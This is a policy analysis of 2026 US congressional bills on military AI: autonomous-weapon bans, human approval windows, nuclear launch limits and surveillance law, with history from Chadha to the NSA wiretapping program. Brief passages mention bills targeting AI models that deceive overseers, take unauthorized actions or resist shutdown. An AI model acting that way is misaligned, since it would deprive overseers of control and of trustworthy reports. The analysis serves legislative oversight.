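The Pentagon's directive has a similar list, but it requires only senior review for weapons not on it. Gillibrand's bill would make those weapons illegal until Congress approved them, and the secretary could not waive the ban. For example, the Pentagon would need an act of Congress, rather than approval from a few senior officials, to field a drone that hunts for military vehicles.

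The bill would also ban some weapons that worry few people. The directive exempts supervised guns that protect uncrewed vessels from missiles, but Gillibrand's list covers only the defense of crewed ones. Her bill also lacks the directive's exclusion for mines, so a sea mine that recognizes the sound of a submarine and launches a torpedo at it would seem to be an autonomous weapon under her definition.

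Even a listed weapon needs a certificate from the secretary, who must confirm, among other things, that its design permits the familiar "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would need this certificate before *developing* a weapon, but the secretary would have to certify that the weapon had already completed realistic operational tests. Read literally, this would stop all new development, even of ordinary homing missiles. A court would probably avoid that result, but Congress should fix the wording.

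### Does the list cover a space-based interceptor?

Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile shield for the United States, is meant to include interceptors in orbit. The Senate's defense spending bill provides $9.4 billion for Golden Dome projects, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. One of these interceptors might have to hit a ballistic missile while the missile's engines are still burning, which would mean firing within about 90 seconds of the missile's launch. Satellites would need part of that time to detect the missile, so software might pick the target and fire unless an officer on the ground canceled the shot. The interceptor would then be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that fires only at an object, but it is unclear whether it would provide "local defense".

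The bill defines local defense as defending a "specifically defined geographic defensive area" or a valuable physical asset for a defined period. The definition sets no maximum size, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the whole United States is a defined area. But the definition also uses the term "point defense", which normally means protecting a single site, and few people would call defending the whole country local.

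The exception also covers only the defense of staffed installations and crewed vehicles or ships, which includes an air base but probably not a city. While a missile is still accelerating, nobody can reliably tell whether it is heading for a base or a city, so the legality of intercepting it at that stage could depend on a fact that nobody knows yet.

The exception for "interception of surface-to-air missiles" also doesn't help. Troops fire surface-to-air missiles from the ground or a ship at something in the air, whereas a ballistic missile attacks a target on the ground. The drafters may have meant interception *by* surface-to-air missiles, such as the Patriot, but an interceptor in orbit isn't one.

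The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes the exception as "local defense (e.g., missile interception)", which suggests that Gillibrand meant to allow missile defense in general. But judges give a sponsor's summary little weight against the words of a statute, and the bill's wording probably doesn't include the interceptor on the list.

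### What a weapon can do and what it is for

The bill copies the directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" by itself, while a semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage" chosen targets. Because the first definition is based on capability and the second on purpose, one weapon can meet both.

The drone with a locked autonomous mode can probably skip the directive's review. The bill's first exception uses the same test of intent, so the drone would probably also be legal under the bill until an update unlocked the mode. Some arms control experts told Responsible Statecraft that workarounds in the Senate bills could make them toothless, and this is probably one such workaround.

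A test based only on capability would be too broad. The ban would cover some homing missiles that navies have used for decades, because crews can fire them without choosing a target first. A better rule might require manufacturers to leave the autonomous software out of any drone that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous. An inspector could check for the software without establishing anyone's intentions.

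### Approval by name

Section 8 provides a way to field a weapon that is not on the list. The secretary sends the armed services committees a request that explains why no semi-autonomous weapon could do the job, specifies limits on time, place and type of target, and includes a legal opinion from the Pentagon's general counsel. Congress must then pass a joint resolution, which, like any other law, needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

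If a committee does nothing for 20 days, the resolution goes to the full chamber. Senators can't amend it and may debate it for at most 10 hours, so a minority couldn't block it with a filibuster. The bill doesn't set a deadline for a House vote, so House leaders could still block a request by not scheduling one.

Approval lasts three years. The ban then returns and the Pentagon has to make its case again, so this sunset clause ends the permission rather than the limit. The secretary must also certify that the weapon has stayed within its approved limits.

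However, the bill's drafting undermines this idea. The bill requires the resolution to name the weapon and its mission, but it prescribes exact wording that leaves a blank only for the date of the secretary's request. The resolution would therefore approve "the autonomous weapon system described in the request" without naming it, and the details would be in a classified annex. The public might not know what Congress had approved, though its members would.

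The prescribed wording also approves only "operational deployment", although section 6 bans development too. The Pentagon might therefore have no fast way to get permission to build a prototype.

### Why Congress has to vote

In the 1970s an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension by its own vote, and the House did so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House's action was invalid. The Court held that when Congress wants to change people's legal rights or duties, both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president. A joint resolution under section 8 meets that requirement.

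Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed took a riskier approach in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the bill on which the Senate committee based much of its text. One of its exceptions covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. It applies if the secretary finds such a weapon "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives and notifies the congressional defense committees, and none of the committees objects within 30 days.

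Any one of these four committees, two in each chamber, could block the exception. The law in *Chadha* worked in much the same way: a suspension of deportation became final if neither chamber voted against it. If the Constitution doesn't allow an entire chamber to veto an official's decision, it is hard to see how it could allow a single committee to do so. Supporters could reply that Congress may attach conditions to an exception it didn't have to grant, but the Court rejected a similar argument in 1983, even though Congress had no obligation to let anyone suspend deportations.

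If a court struck down the committees' veto, it would also have to decide whether the rest of the exception survived. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court removed the veto but left the official's power in place. If a court did the same here, the secretary could field unmonitored weapons over any objection after notifying Congress and waiting 30 days. Coons and Reed could prevent this by adding a sentence that voids the whole exception if a court strikes down the veto.

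The question might never reach a court. Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into laws since 1983, and departments often respect them because the same committees influence their budgets. But a secretary who badly wanted a weapon could treat a committee's objection as nonbinding.

Congress could lawfully require the Pentagon to wait 30 days while legislators considered a law against the weapon, but the president could veto that law. Congress adopted a similar system for arms sales after *Chadha*. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. Under Gillibrand's section 8, by contrast, either chamber could block a weapon by not approving it.

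### Signatures and incident reports

Gillibrand's ban applies only to weapons, but section 3 of her bill also covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before the Pentagon used such software in a real mission, an official ranked at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that the software had passed testing and legal review and kept adequate logs. An inspector could easily check for the official's signature, but the bill requires each step only "as appropriate to the application".

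The bill exempts tests only if they take place in "a controlled environment", so the Pentagon couldn't avoid approval by calling a combat mission an experiment. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category of AI, or notice within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. A second targeting program might not require notice, because it could fall in the same category as the first.

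Section 5 would require companies that supply the most advanced AI models to report problems to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report theft of a model, tampering with its training data, or attempts by a foreign adversary to gain access, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behavior, such as deception or unauthorized actions by a model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress, so legislators could learn of a theft up to 10 days after the company discovered it, and of deception up to 14 days after.

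The deadlines are fixed rules, but the duty to report worrying behavior depends on what Pentagon guidance specifies or what "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". The secretary also decides which models are advanced enough for the duty to apply. A supplier that can't see how the military uses its model on a classified network would find problems mostly through its own tests. Section 5 doesn't expressly require a company to report that the Pentagon has used a model for a forbidden purpose.

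The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill by California Democrat Adam Schiff, comes closer to filling that gap. It would protect people who report misuse of AI and give them confidential and anonymous channels, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. It would also require tests with a realistic civilian presence, which Just Security considers part of the most complete testing framework in the Senate bills. The bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements", but a broad class could make one officer accountable for thousands of strikes that he or she never examined.

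### Do five seconds allow judgment?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and the law would exclude defensive weapons that must respond immediately.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time adds little after about seven. One of its sources is a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving, in which 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then tried to reconstruct where the cars had been. Their accuracy leveled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

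Five seconds is therefore short even for understanding a road. An officer deciding on a strike may need to know whether a building is still a barracks, and looking at the same image for longer may not reveal that. ARI's own evidence from air defense also supports a longer minimum, since ARI argues that an operator with 10 seconds or less can't properly assess and override a recommendation.

With a minimum of five seconds per target, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes, so the minimum would hardly have slowed the first day of strikes on Iran. If one operator supervised 20 drones that all found targets at once, the five-second windows would overlap, and the operator would have an average of a quarter of a second for each target. A statute could prevent this by requiring the windows to run one after another.

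The statute would also have to specify what happens if the operator does nothing. ARI wants people to approve attacks, but a manufacturer could claim to provide a five-second window by building a weapon that fires when a countdown ends unless someone stops it. Inaction would then count as approval, even if the operator was distracted or dead.

ARI recounts an incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that shows how someone can take a required step without making the decision it is supposed to represent. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire without a deliberate human action. An officer later ordered them to ready status, not knowing or not remembering that this would make the system fire automatically.

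Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), by a retired Army general and a defense-technology executive, argues that the final click may become "a ritual". It favors having commanders set the area, duration, target type and abort conditions in advance. It also compares tank gunners, who could qualify by identifying 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards, with experimental software that was right about 98.8 percent of the time. The first figure is a passing grade and the second comes from recognition tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy in battle.

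Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, made a similar point at a congressional hearing in September. She told legislators that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time.

A five-second minimum for human approval would mostly produce a recorded click, but the record has some value. If a log contained 400 consecutive approvals, each made after 5.1 seconds, an investigator would have good evidence that the officer was just waiting for the time to pass. The minimum would also make human approval the default and require officials to justify removing it, which is probably a better argument for the proposal than the number itself.

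### A second source for five years

Four representatives, including one Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) on 16 July. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system to kill. This requirement is weak because the word "or" means the Pentagon could choose oversight alone.

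The bill's temporary rule is much stricter. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator must verify "any target" of such a system. A drone that searches for vehicles finds its targets after launch, so nobody can verify them unless it reports back before it fires. On the natural reading, the United States could not use such drones without human checks for five years, even though the bill never bans them. The Pentagon might reply that a commander can verify a type of target in advance, but "any target" is an odd way to say that.

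Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that commanders would have to use a non-AI source. The bill's wording is looser, requiring "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". An AI-written report would no longer be exclusively AI-generated if an analyst added one sentence to it. A lawyer could also argue that the restriction applies only to "data", in which case a second AI system would count as a secondary source.

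An officer could also comply by looking at the drone video that the software had analyzed, since a camera, not the software, produced it. This might catch a wrong label but not a problem with the video itself. The second source also does not have to be recent, so in a case like the Minab school strike, an old file that described the building as military could satisfy the rule. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the second source to be independent of the first and no older than a set number of days.

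The bill exempts any "United States missile defense system", which clearly covers the space-based interceptor. But President Trump's 2025 order for a missile shield also called for defeating missiles before launch, so the Pentagon could argue that a drone hunting for launchers on the ground is part of the system too.

| | Gillibrand's bill | Coons-Reed bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-based interceptor that an officer can stop | Probably illegal without a vote of Congress | Exempt from review | Exempt |
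| Drone that hunts for vehicles | Illegal without a vote of Congress | Allowed after review | A person must verify targets for five years |
| Software that recommends targets | Needs a senior official's written approval | Needs review, with a disputed exemption | A person must verify targets for five years |

None of these three bills sets a penalty for a breach or lets an injured person sue. The House bill would require the Pentagon to report how often the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how often they had caught a mistake. Legislators deciding whether to extend the five-year rule would therefore learn more about its drawbacks than its benefits.

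### Do fixed rules go out of date?

The usual military objection is that technology changes faster than statutes. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports congressional oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves.

Some numbers are out of date before Congress votes on them. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Valerie Foushee proposed in June, would cut off money for "advanced" AI systems that show they can resist shutdown or deceive the people in charge of them. One test for "advanced" is whether training took more than 10²³ calculations. OpenAI used about three times that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the threshold would cover practically every leading model of the past six years. The secretary would review the prohibitions every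 year and recommend changes, but only Congress could change the number.

Expiry dates and fast-track votes answer much of this objection. Congress already approves money for individual aircraft and ships every year, so a vote on a named weapon would not be unusual. If there were a strong case that a weapon was urgently needed, both chambers could approve it within days. Gillibrand's procedure would also make legislators take responsibility for the decision, instead of leaving it to a secretary's private judgment about what is "appropriate".

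Frequent software updates are harder to deal with. Congress might approve a drone in March, and by June the manufacturer could have replaced the program that selects its targets. Section 8 doesn't specify whether the approval would still apply. Requiring a vote on every update could leave troops stuck with old software, but without any further votes, the weapon could become very different from the one Congress approved. A reasonable compromise would be to require a new vote only when an update added a type of target or enlarged the area in which the weapon could operate.

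Gillibrand announced in June that the Senate committee had included her AI oversight provisions in its defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026). But the committee's ban on autonomous weapons uses the standard "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of her list. Reed is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He helped write the bill on which the committee based its text, so the next Congress may well start from that standard again.

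## Limits on AI in nuclear launch

Hardly anyone in government argues that software should be able to start a nuclear war. The United States, China, Britain and France have each said that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a ban that Democrats had proposed. Yet the only provision Congress has enacted on the subject, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, forbids nothing. Governments have said much less about AI's part in the steps before a launch, which include detecting an attack, planning targets and advising a president.

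### From the posture review to section 1638

The Nuclear Posture Review is an administration's main public statement of nuclear policy. The 2022 edition promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to work that comes before the decision, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile. But the review only states policy, so a later president can drop it. In February 2023 the State Department put a similar sentence into a political declaration on military AI, which was not binding either. The version that other countries began endorsing that November left the sentence out.

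Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to turn the policy into law in April 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, without "meaningful human control". It defined this as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. Knowingly violating a spending ban of this kind is a federal crime, though prosecutors are not known to have charged anyone with it. The bill never left committee, and AGORA lists it as defunct, although some news sites have described it as law.

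In October 2024 the Biden White House made the posture review's promise binding on the Pentagon by including removal of the human from the loop in a list of forbidden AI uses. The promise remained binding until President Trump cancelled the list in June 2026. There is no public sign that the Pentagon changed its launch procedures afterward.

Section 1638, which Biden signed into law in December 2024, is harder to repeal but much weaker in content. It makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control over the final authorization. That is an overstatement, because the section gives no official a duty and sets no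 penalty, so a president who ignored it would not violate any prohibition. It also protects human action only in *carrying out* a decision. Congress mostly saw opportunities for AI to make early-warning networks more secure, though it urged care.

### Three formulas and a warning system

Suppose US satellites detect the heat of several missile launches in the Pacific. An AI system combines the satellite data with intelligence reports, gives the president a 97 percent probability that an attack is under way, and recommends one of the military's prepared responses. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning and carry out an order. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide.

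Sen. Slotkin's bill in the U.S. Senate bans AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". It doesn't cover the warning system, which neither launches nor detonates weapons. The bill might not even stop AI from deciding to launch, as long as officers carried out the decision, because "execution" usually means the steps that follow a decision. Slotkin's office describes the broader aim of keeping the decision "solely with the Commander in Chief".

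Her wording may also forbid something nobody wants to ban. Some US submarine warheads have a fuze that measures altitude in flight and calculates the best moment to explode. The bill borrows an earlier statute's broad definition of AI, which covers machines that make predictions or decisions to meet goals people have set, so a lawyer could argue that the fuze is AI and that it detonates a nuclear weapon.

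Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate also forbids the use of AI to select nuclear targets. This ban doesn't affect the warning, but it might affect the recommendation, because each prepared response includes a list of targets. If the AI recommends a strike on missile silos and the president agrees, it is unclear which of them selected the silos. The Pentagon would say the president did, just as it can say that an officer who approves a target in Maven has selected it. The ban would matter more in peacetime planning, although the same doubt arises there if software finds a mobile launcher in satellite images and a planner adds it to the list.

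Other parts of Gillibrand's bill would probably do more about the warning system than the ban would. They treat nuclear command and control as a high-consequence use of AI. If the secretary designated the warning system as such a use, it would need the same written approval as targeting software, and the people who rely on it would need enough information to understand the basis for its recommendations, as far as feasible. The bill also mistakenly lists nuclear target selection and launch among the uses that an official may approve, and then forbids both. The ban should prevail, but Congress would do better to delete the entry.

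The third formula is a duty to keep a human in the decision. The warning system easily satisfies it because the president decides. The posture review's version also requires a human to take part in "informing" the president, but an officer could arguably meet that requirement by reading the AI's report aloud.

| Formula | AI launches by itself | AI picks nuclear targets | AI reports an attack and recommends a response |
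|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in "execution" (Slotkin) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| No AI in target selection either (Gillibrand) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Report allowed, recommendation disputed |
| A human in the decision | Forbidden | Allowed if a person approves | Allowed |

The Senate committee's defense bill forbids the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and the Arms Control Association notes that it leaves out targeting. Using AI "for" a decision could mean letting it decide or letting it help. If it includes helping, the ban would rule out AI recommendations and perhaps AI warnings too, which none of the other formulas clearly does. The Pentagon would surely prefer the narrower reading. It could also cite the clause that protects rapid deployment of AI in a "national security crisis", and it is hard to imagine a nuclear decision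 outside such a crisis.

Both senators' bills restrict only the Pentagon. Neither bill would apply if a White House aide asked a commercial AI model how the president should respond.

### How much does the president's judgment add?

A human decision is only as good as the evidence behind it, and alarms about rare events are often false. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack, real attacks come on average once in 100 years, and false alarms once in 10. The chance that a given alarm is real is then:

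0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 9 percent

An alarm is much more likely to be real in a severe crisis. If the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 percent and false alarms are no more frequent than usual, an alarm that week is real about 84 percent of the time. A president who retaliated would still have roughly a one-in-six chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

AI could help by filtering out false alarms. If it cut them to one every 100 years, an alarm in ordinary times would have a 50 percent chance of being real, instead of 9 percent. But nobody can test such a system on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have never been any. The 97 percent on the president's screen would depend on simulations and on an assumption about how likely an attack was before the alarm. A president might also defer to the software too readily, as participants did in the simulated drone strikes.

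In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five missiles were on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The warning had been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, not to launch missiles, so under Slotkin's wording the Pentagon could give a job like his to software, while the posture review's wording would keep a person in it.

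A more precise limit could forbid AI from recommending a nuclear response and require officers to check any warning against a second type of sensor, using data that the AI has not processed. The US military already looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar. An auditor could check during exercises whether officers follow the requirement. The main drawback is delay, because ground radar detects a distant missile several minutes after a satellite does. A commander who fears losing the missile silos may not want to wait.

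### What the leaders wrote and what officials said

After President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). This was the two countries' first such statement, and each government put it in writing. However, it was not a treaty, and it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It had no equivalent of the posture review's word "informing", so China made no commitment on warning systems.

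The statements from 2026 are more general. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the two countries would hold a regular AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a mutual notification system, but he did not say what would trigger a notice.

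Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the official Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The remark didn't mention nuclear weapons. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

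Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean almost anything, and neither government has defined a "major" action. The 2024 sentence is still the clearer commitment on nuclear launch.

Trump and Xi also agreed to a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but doesn't mention AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

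### Russia, Britain and France

Britain and France have accepted the broader American wording. In a 2022 joint paper with the United States for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. In its defense AI strategy of the same year, Britain also promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI. These are political commitments, which a new government could withdraw.

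Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge about AI. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but Russia also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, built to send launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions and a small crew in a bunker made the final choice. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service. If those accounts are right, Perimeter keeps a human in the decision, but the crew makes it rather than the president.

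### Verification and self-interest

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a computer in a command bunker advises an officer or sends the launch order itself. An inspector could learn what the software does by reading it, but an update could change it after the inspection. Nuclear powers are unlikely to allow such inspections anyway, because the code might show an enemy how to block or fake a launch order. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen agreement.

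This may matter less for nuclear launch than for the use of other weapons. A country that let software fire its missiles would risk provoking a retaliatory strike through a programming error, and its leader would be giving up the most important power of the office. Keeping a person in charge is therefore usually the better choice even if a rival cheats. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union responded to that fear with Perimeter. Britain's prime ministers instead write a letter to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine, with instructions to follow if the government no longer exists. Britain can rely on these letters partly because it always keeps a submarine at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find it, so nobody has to launch in a hurry.

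Self-interest restrains the use of AI much less in warning and advice, where every government wants more speed. According to BusinessLIVE, the Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. More missiles that can launch quickly give both sides a reason to automate how they assess warnings. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

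Some limits in this area do not require inspections. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create a risk of nuclear war. The notification system that Bessent proposed to China could include the same duty and extend it to known faults in warning software. A government would have good reason to give this notice, since the other side might see the same false alarm.

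## Limits on domestic surveillance

Presidents have their own reason not to let software launch nuclear weapons, because doing so would mean giving up power. Intelligence agencies gain power when software analyzes citizens' data, so restraint on domestic surveillance has to come mostly from law. Congress passed such a law in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, with firmer wording and heavier penalties than any of the military AI bills of 2026. After the attacks of September 2001, the executive branch evaded it for more than five years.

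### What the 1978 law required

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) followed a Senate investigation that uncovered decades of spying on Americans, including Martin Luther King. To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government needed an order from a special court that sits in secret, and had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, agents could start a wiretap first and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit Congress raised to 72 hours in December 2001. After a declaration of war, the president could wiretap without orders for 15 days, which gave Congress time to consider changing the law.

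FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap laws were the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance. An official who deliberately broke FISA could go to prison for up to five years, and victims could sue for damages. The law was also close to a bright-line rule, because an investigator could usually establish a breach by checking whether a court order existed.

### How the wiretapping program evaded it

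On 4 October 2001 President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, to intercept international calls and emails without court orders if it suspected one party of links to terrorism. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. A month after the program began, John Yoo of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote the main legal opinion, which argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) could not restrict the president's power to gather intelligence in wartime. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reported that Yoo had not discussed the Supreme Court's steel seizure decision or the FISA provision that allows surveillance without court orders for 15 days after a declaration of war.

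Almost any specialist would have raised both objections, but hardly any could, because Yoo was at first the only OLC lawyer who knew about the program and the White House would not let the NSA's own lawyers read his opinion. The OLC was soon writing secret opinions on torture as well.

The NSA also needed the telephone companies, because the calls ran through their networks. The government regularly sent them letters saying that the president had authorized the surveillance and that it was lawful, and several large companies cooperated. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, which served much of the western United States, had refused to hand over its customers' call records. Qwest asked the NSA to go to the FISA court first, and the NSA declined, partly because it feared the court would say no. The refusal protected Qwest's customers but did not stop the program. Anthropic's exclusion of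 mass surveillance has the same weakness, since it applies only to Anthropic's own models.

The program first met serious resistance in 2004, when Jack Goldsmith, the new head of OLC, concluded that he could not defend the bulk collection of internet records. Deputy Attorney General James Comey, standing in for the hospitalized Attorney General John Ashcroft, then refused to sign the program's renewal. On 10 March two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, and he refused too. Bush renewed the program anyway. The letters to the companies for that period cited the White House counsel's judgment, instead of the attorney general's, that the surveillance was lawful, and the companies kept cooperating.

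Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign, and Bush gave way on the internet records. The FISA court let the NSA resume collecting them that July. The wiretapping continued, but on a new legal basis: Goldsmith argued that Congress had authorized it by voting in 2001 to use force. The public learned of the program only in December 2005, when The New York Times published a story it had held for about a year at the government's request. The administration put the wiretapping under court orders in January 2007, and prosecutors never charged an official for it.

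Customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies. In July 2008 Congress told the courts to dismiss them if the attorney general certified that a company had received one of the government's letters. Judges therefore never had to decide whether the surveillance had been lawful. Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrible attack, and that punishing them would discourage companies from helping in the next emergency. But the next company to receive such a letter has less reason to do as Qwest did and insist on a court order.

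The 2008 act also improved FISA by requiring "express" statutory authorization for any addition to the exclusive means of surveillance, so a general vote for war should no longer be enough. Adding "expressly" to the exception for other statutes in the Senate committee's AI bans would rule out the same argument there.

### Why the courts gave little remedy

A person must show an injury to have standing to sue, and injury from secret surveillance is hard to prove. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a suit by activists whose protests the Army had been watching and recording in a computer data bank. The majority held that feeling deterred from speaking by the existence of such a system was not a sufficient injury.

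In *ACLU v. NSA*, lawyers, journalists and scholars who often spoke with people in the Middle East challenged the NSA's wiretapping and won in a Detroit court in 2006. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 by two votes to one, because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own calls. The state secrets privilege prevented them from finding out whether it had.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) concerned Section 702, the part of the 2008 act that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad under general procedures that the FISA court approves once a year, without a separate court order for each target. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the plaintiffs had no standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". They would have had to show that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do it, get the court's approval,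 succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. Some plaintiffs had paid for flights to meet contacts in person to avoid calling them, but the majority held that spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending did not give them standing.

Government lawyers had assured the Court that criminal defendants could bring a challenge, because prosecutors would tell them if evidence came from this surveillance. At the time, prosecutors were not telling defendants when the surveillance had led to evidence indirectly. They started doing so later in 2013.

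One group of plaintiffs did get proof when the government accidentally gave lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, a classified document that indicated it had wiretapped them. Courts would not let them use the document, but in 2010 a judge found enough public evidence to rule in their favor and awarded two lawyers about $20,000 each. An appeals court reversed the award in 2012, ruling that FISA's damages section does not allow suits against the government itself.

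A right to sue over AI surveillance would therefore need at least an explicit waiver of the government's immunity and a way for people to learn that the government had tracked them, both of which FISA lacked. Criminal wiretap law already requires notice to the target, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though a judge can postpone it. Congress could require similar notice for AI searches, with longer delays for classified cases.

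### What the government can buy

The NSA needed the phone companies in 2001, but an agency can now buy much of what it wants from data brokers. A broker's location records usually identify a phone by a code rather than its owner's name. Software can often supply the name by finding where the phone spends each night and looking up who lives there. *Unique in the Crowd* (Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone data on 1.5 million people and found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95 percent of them.

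Once software has a person's name, it can link it to their public posts, purchases and contacts. Tech Policy Press' *The Good Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that AI can infer people's relationships, habits and political views from data, but may also wrongly mark them as threats, particularly when it analyzes languages other than English. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to evaluate whether their AI is lawful and effective, but this duty does not limit what the agencies may analyze.

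In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government needs a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records with a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court reasoned that such records reveal a person's private life almost as completely as an ankle monitor would. It went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling 6–3 that police had carried out a search when they compelled Google to provide location data for phones near a crime scene, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

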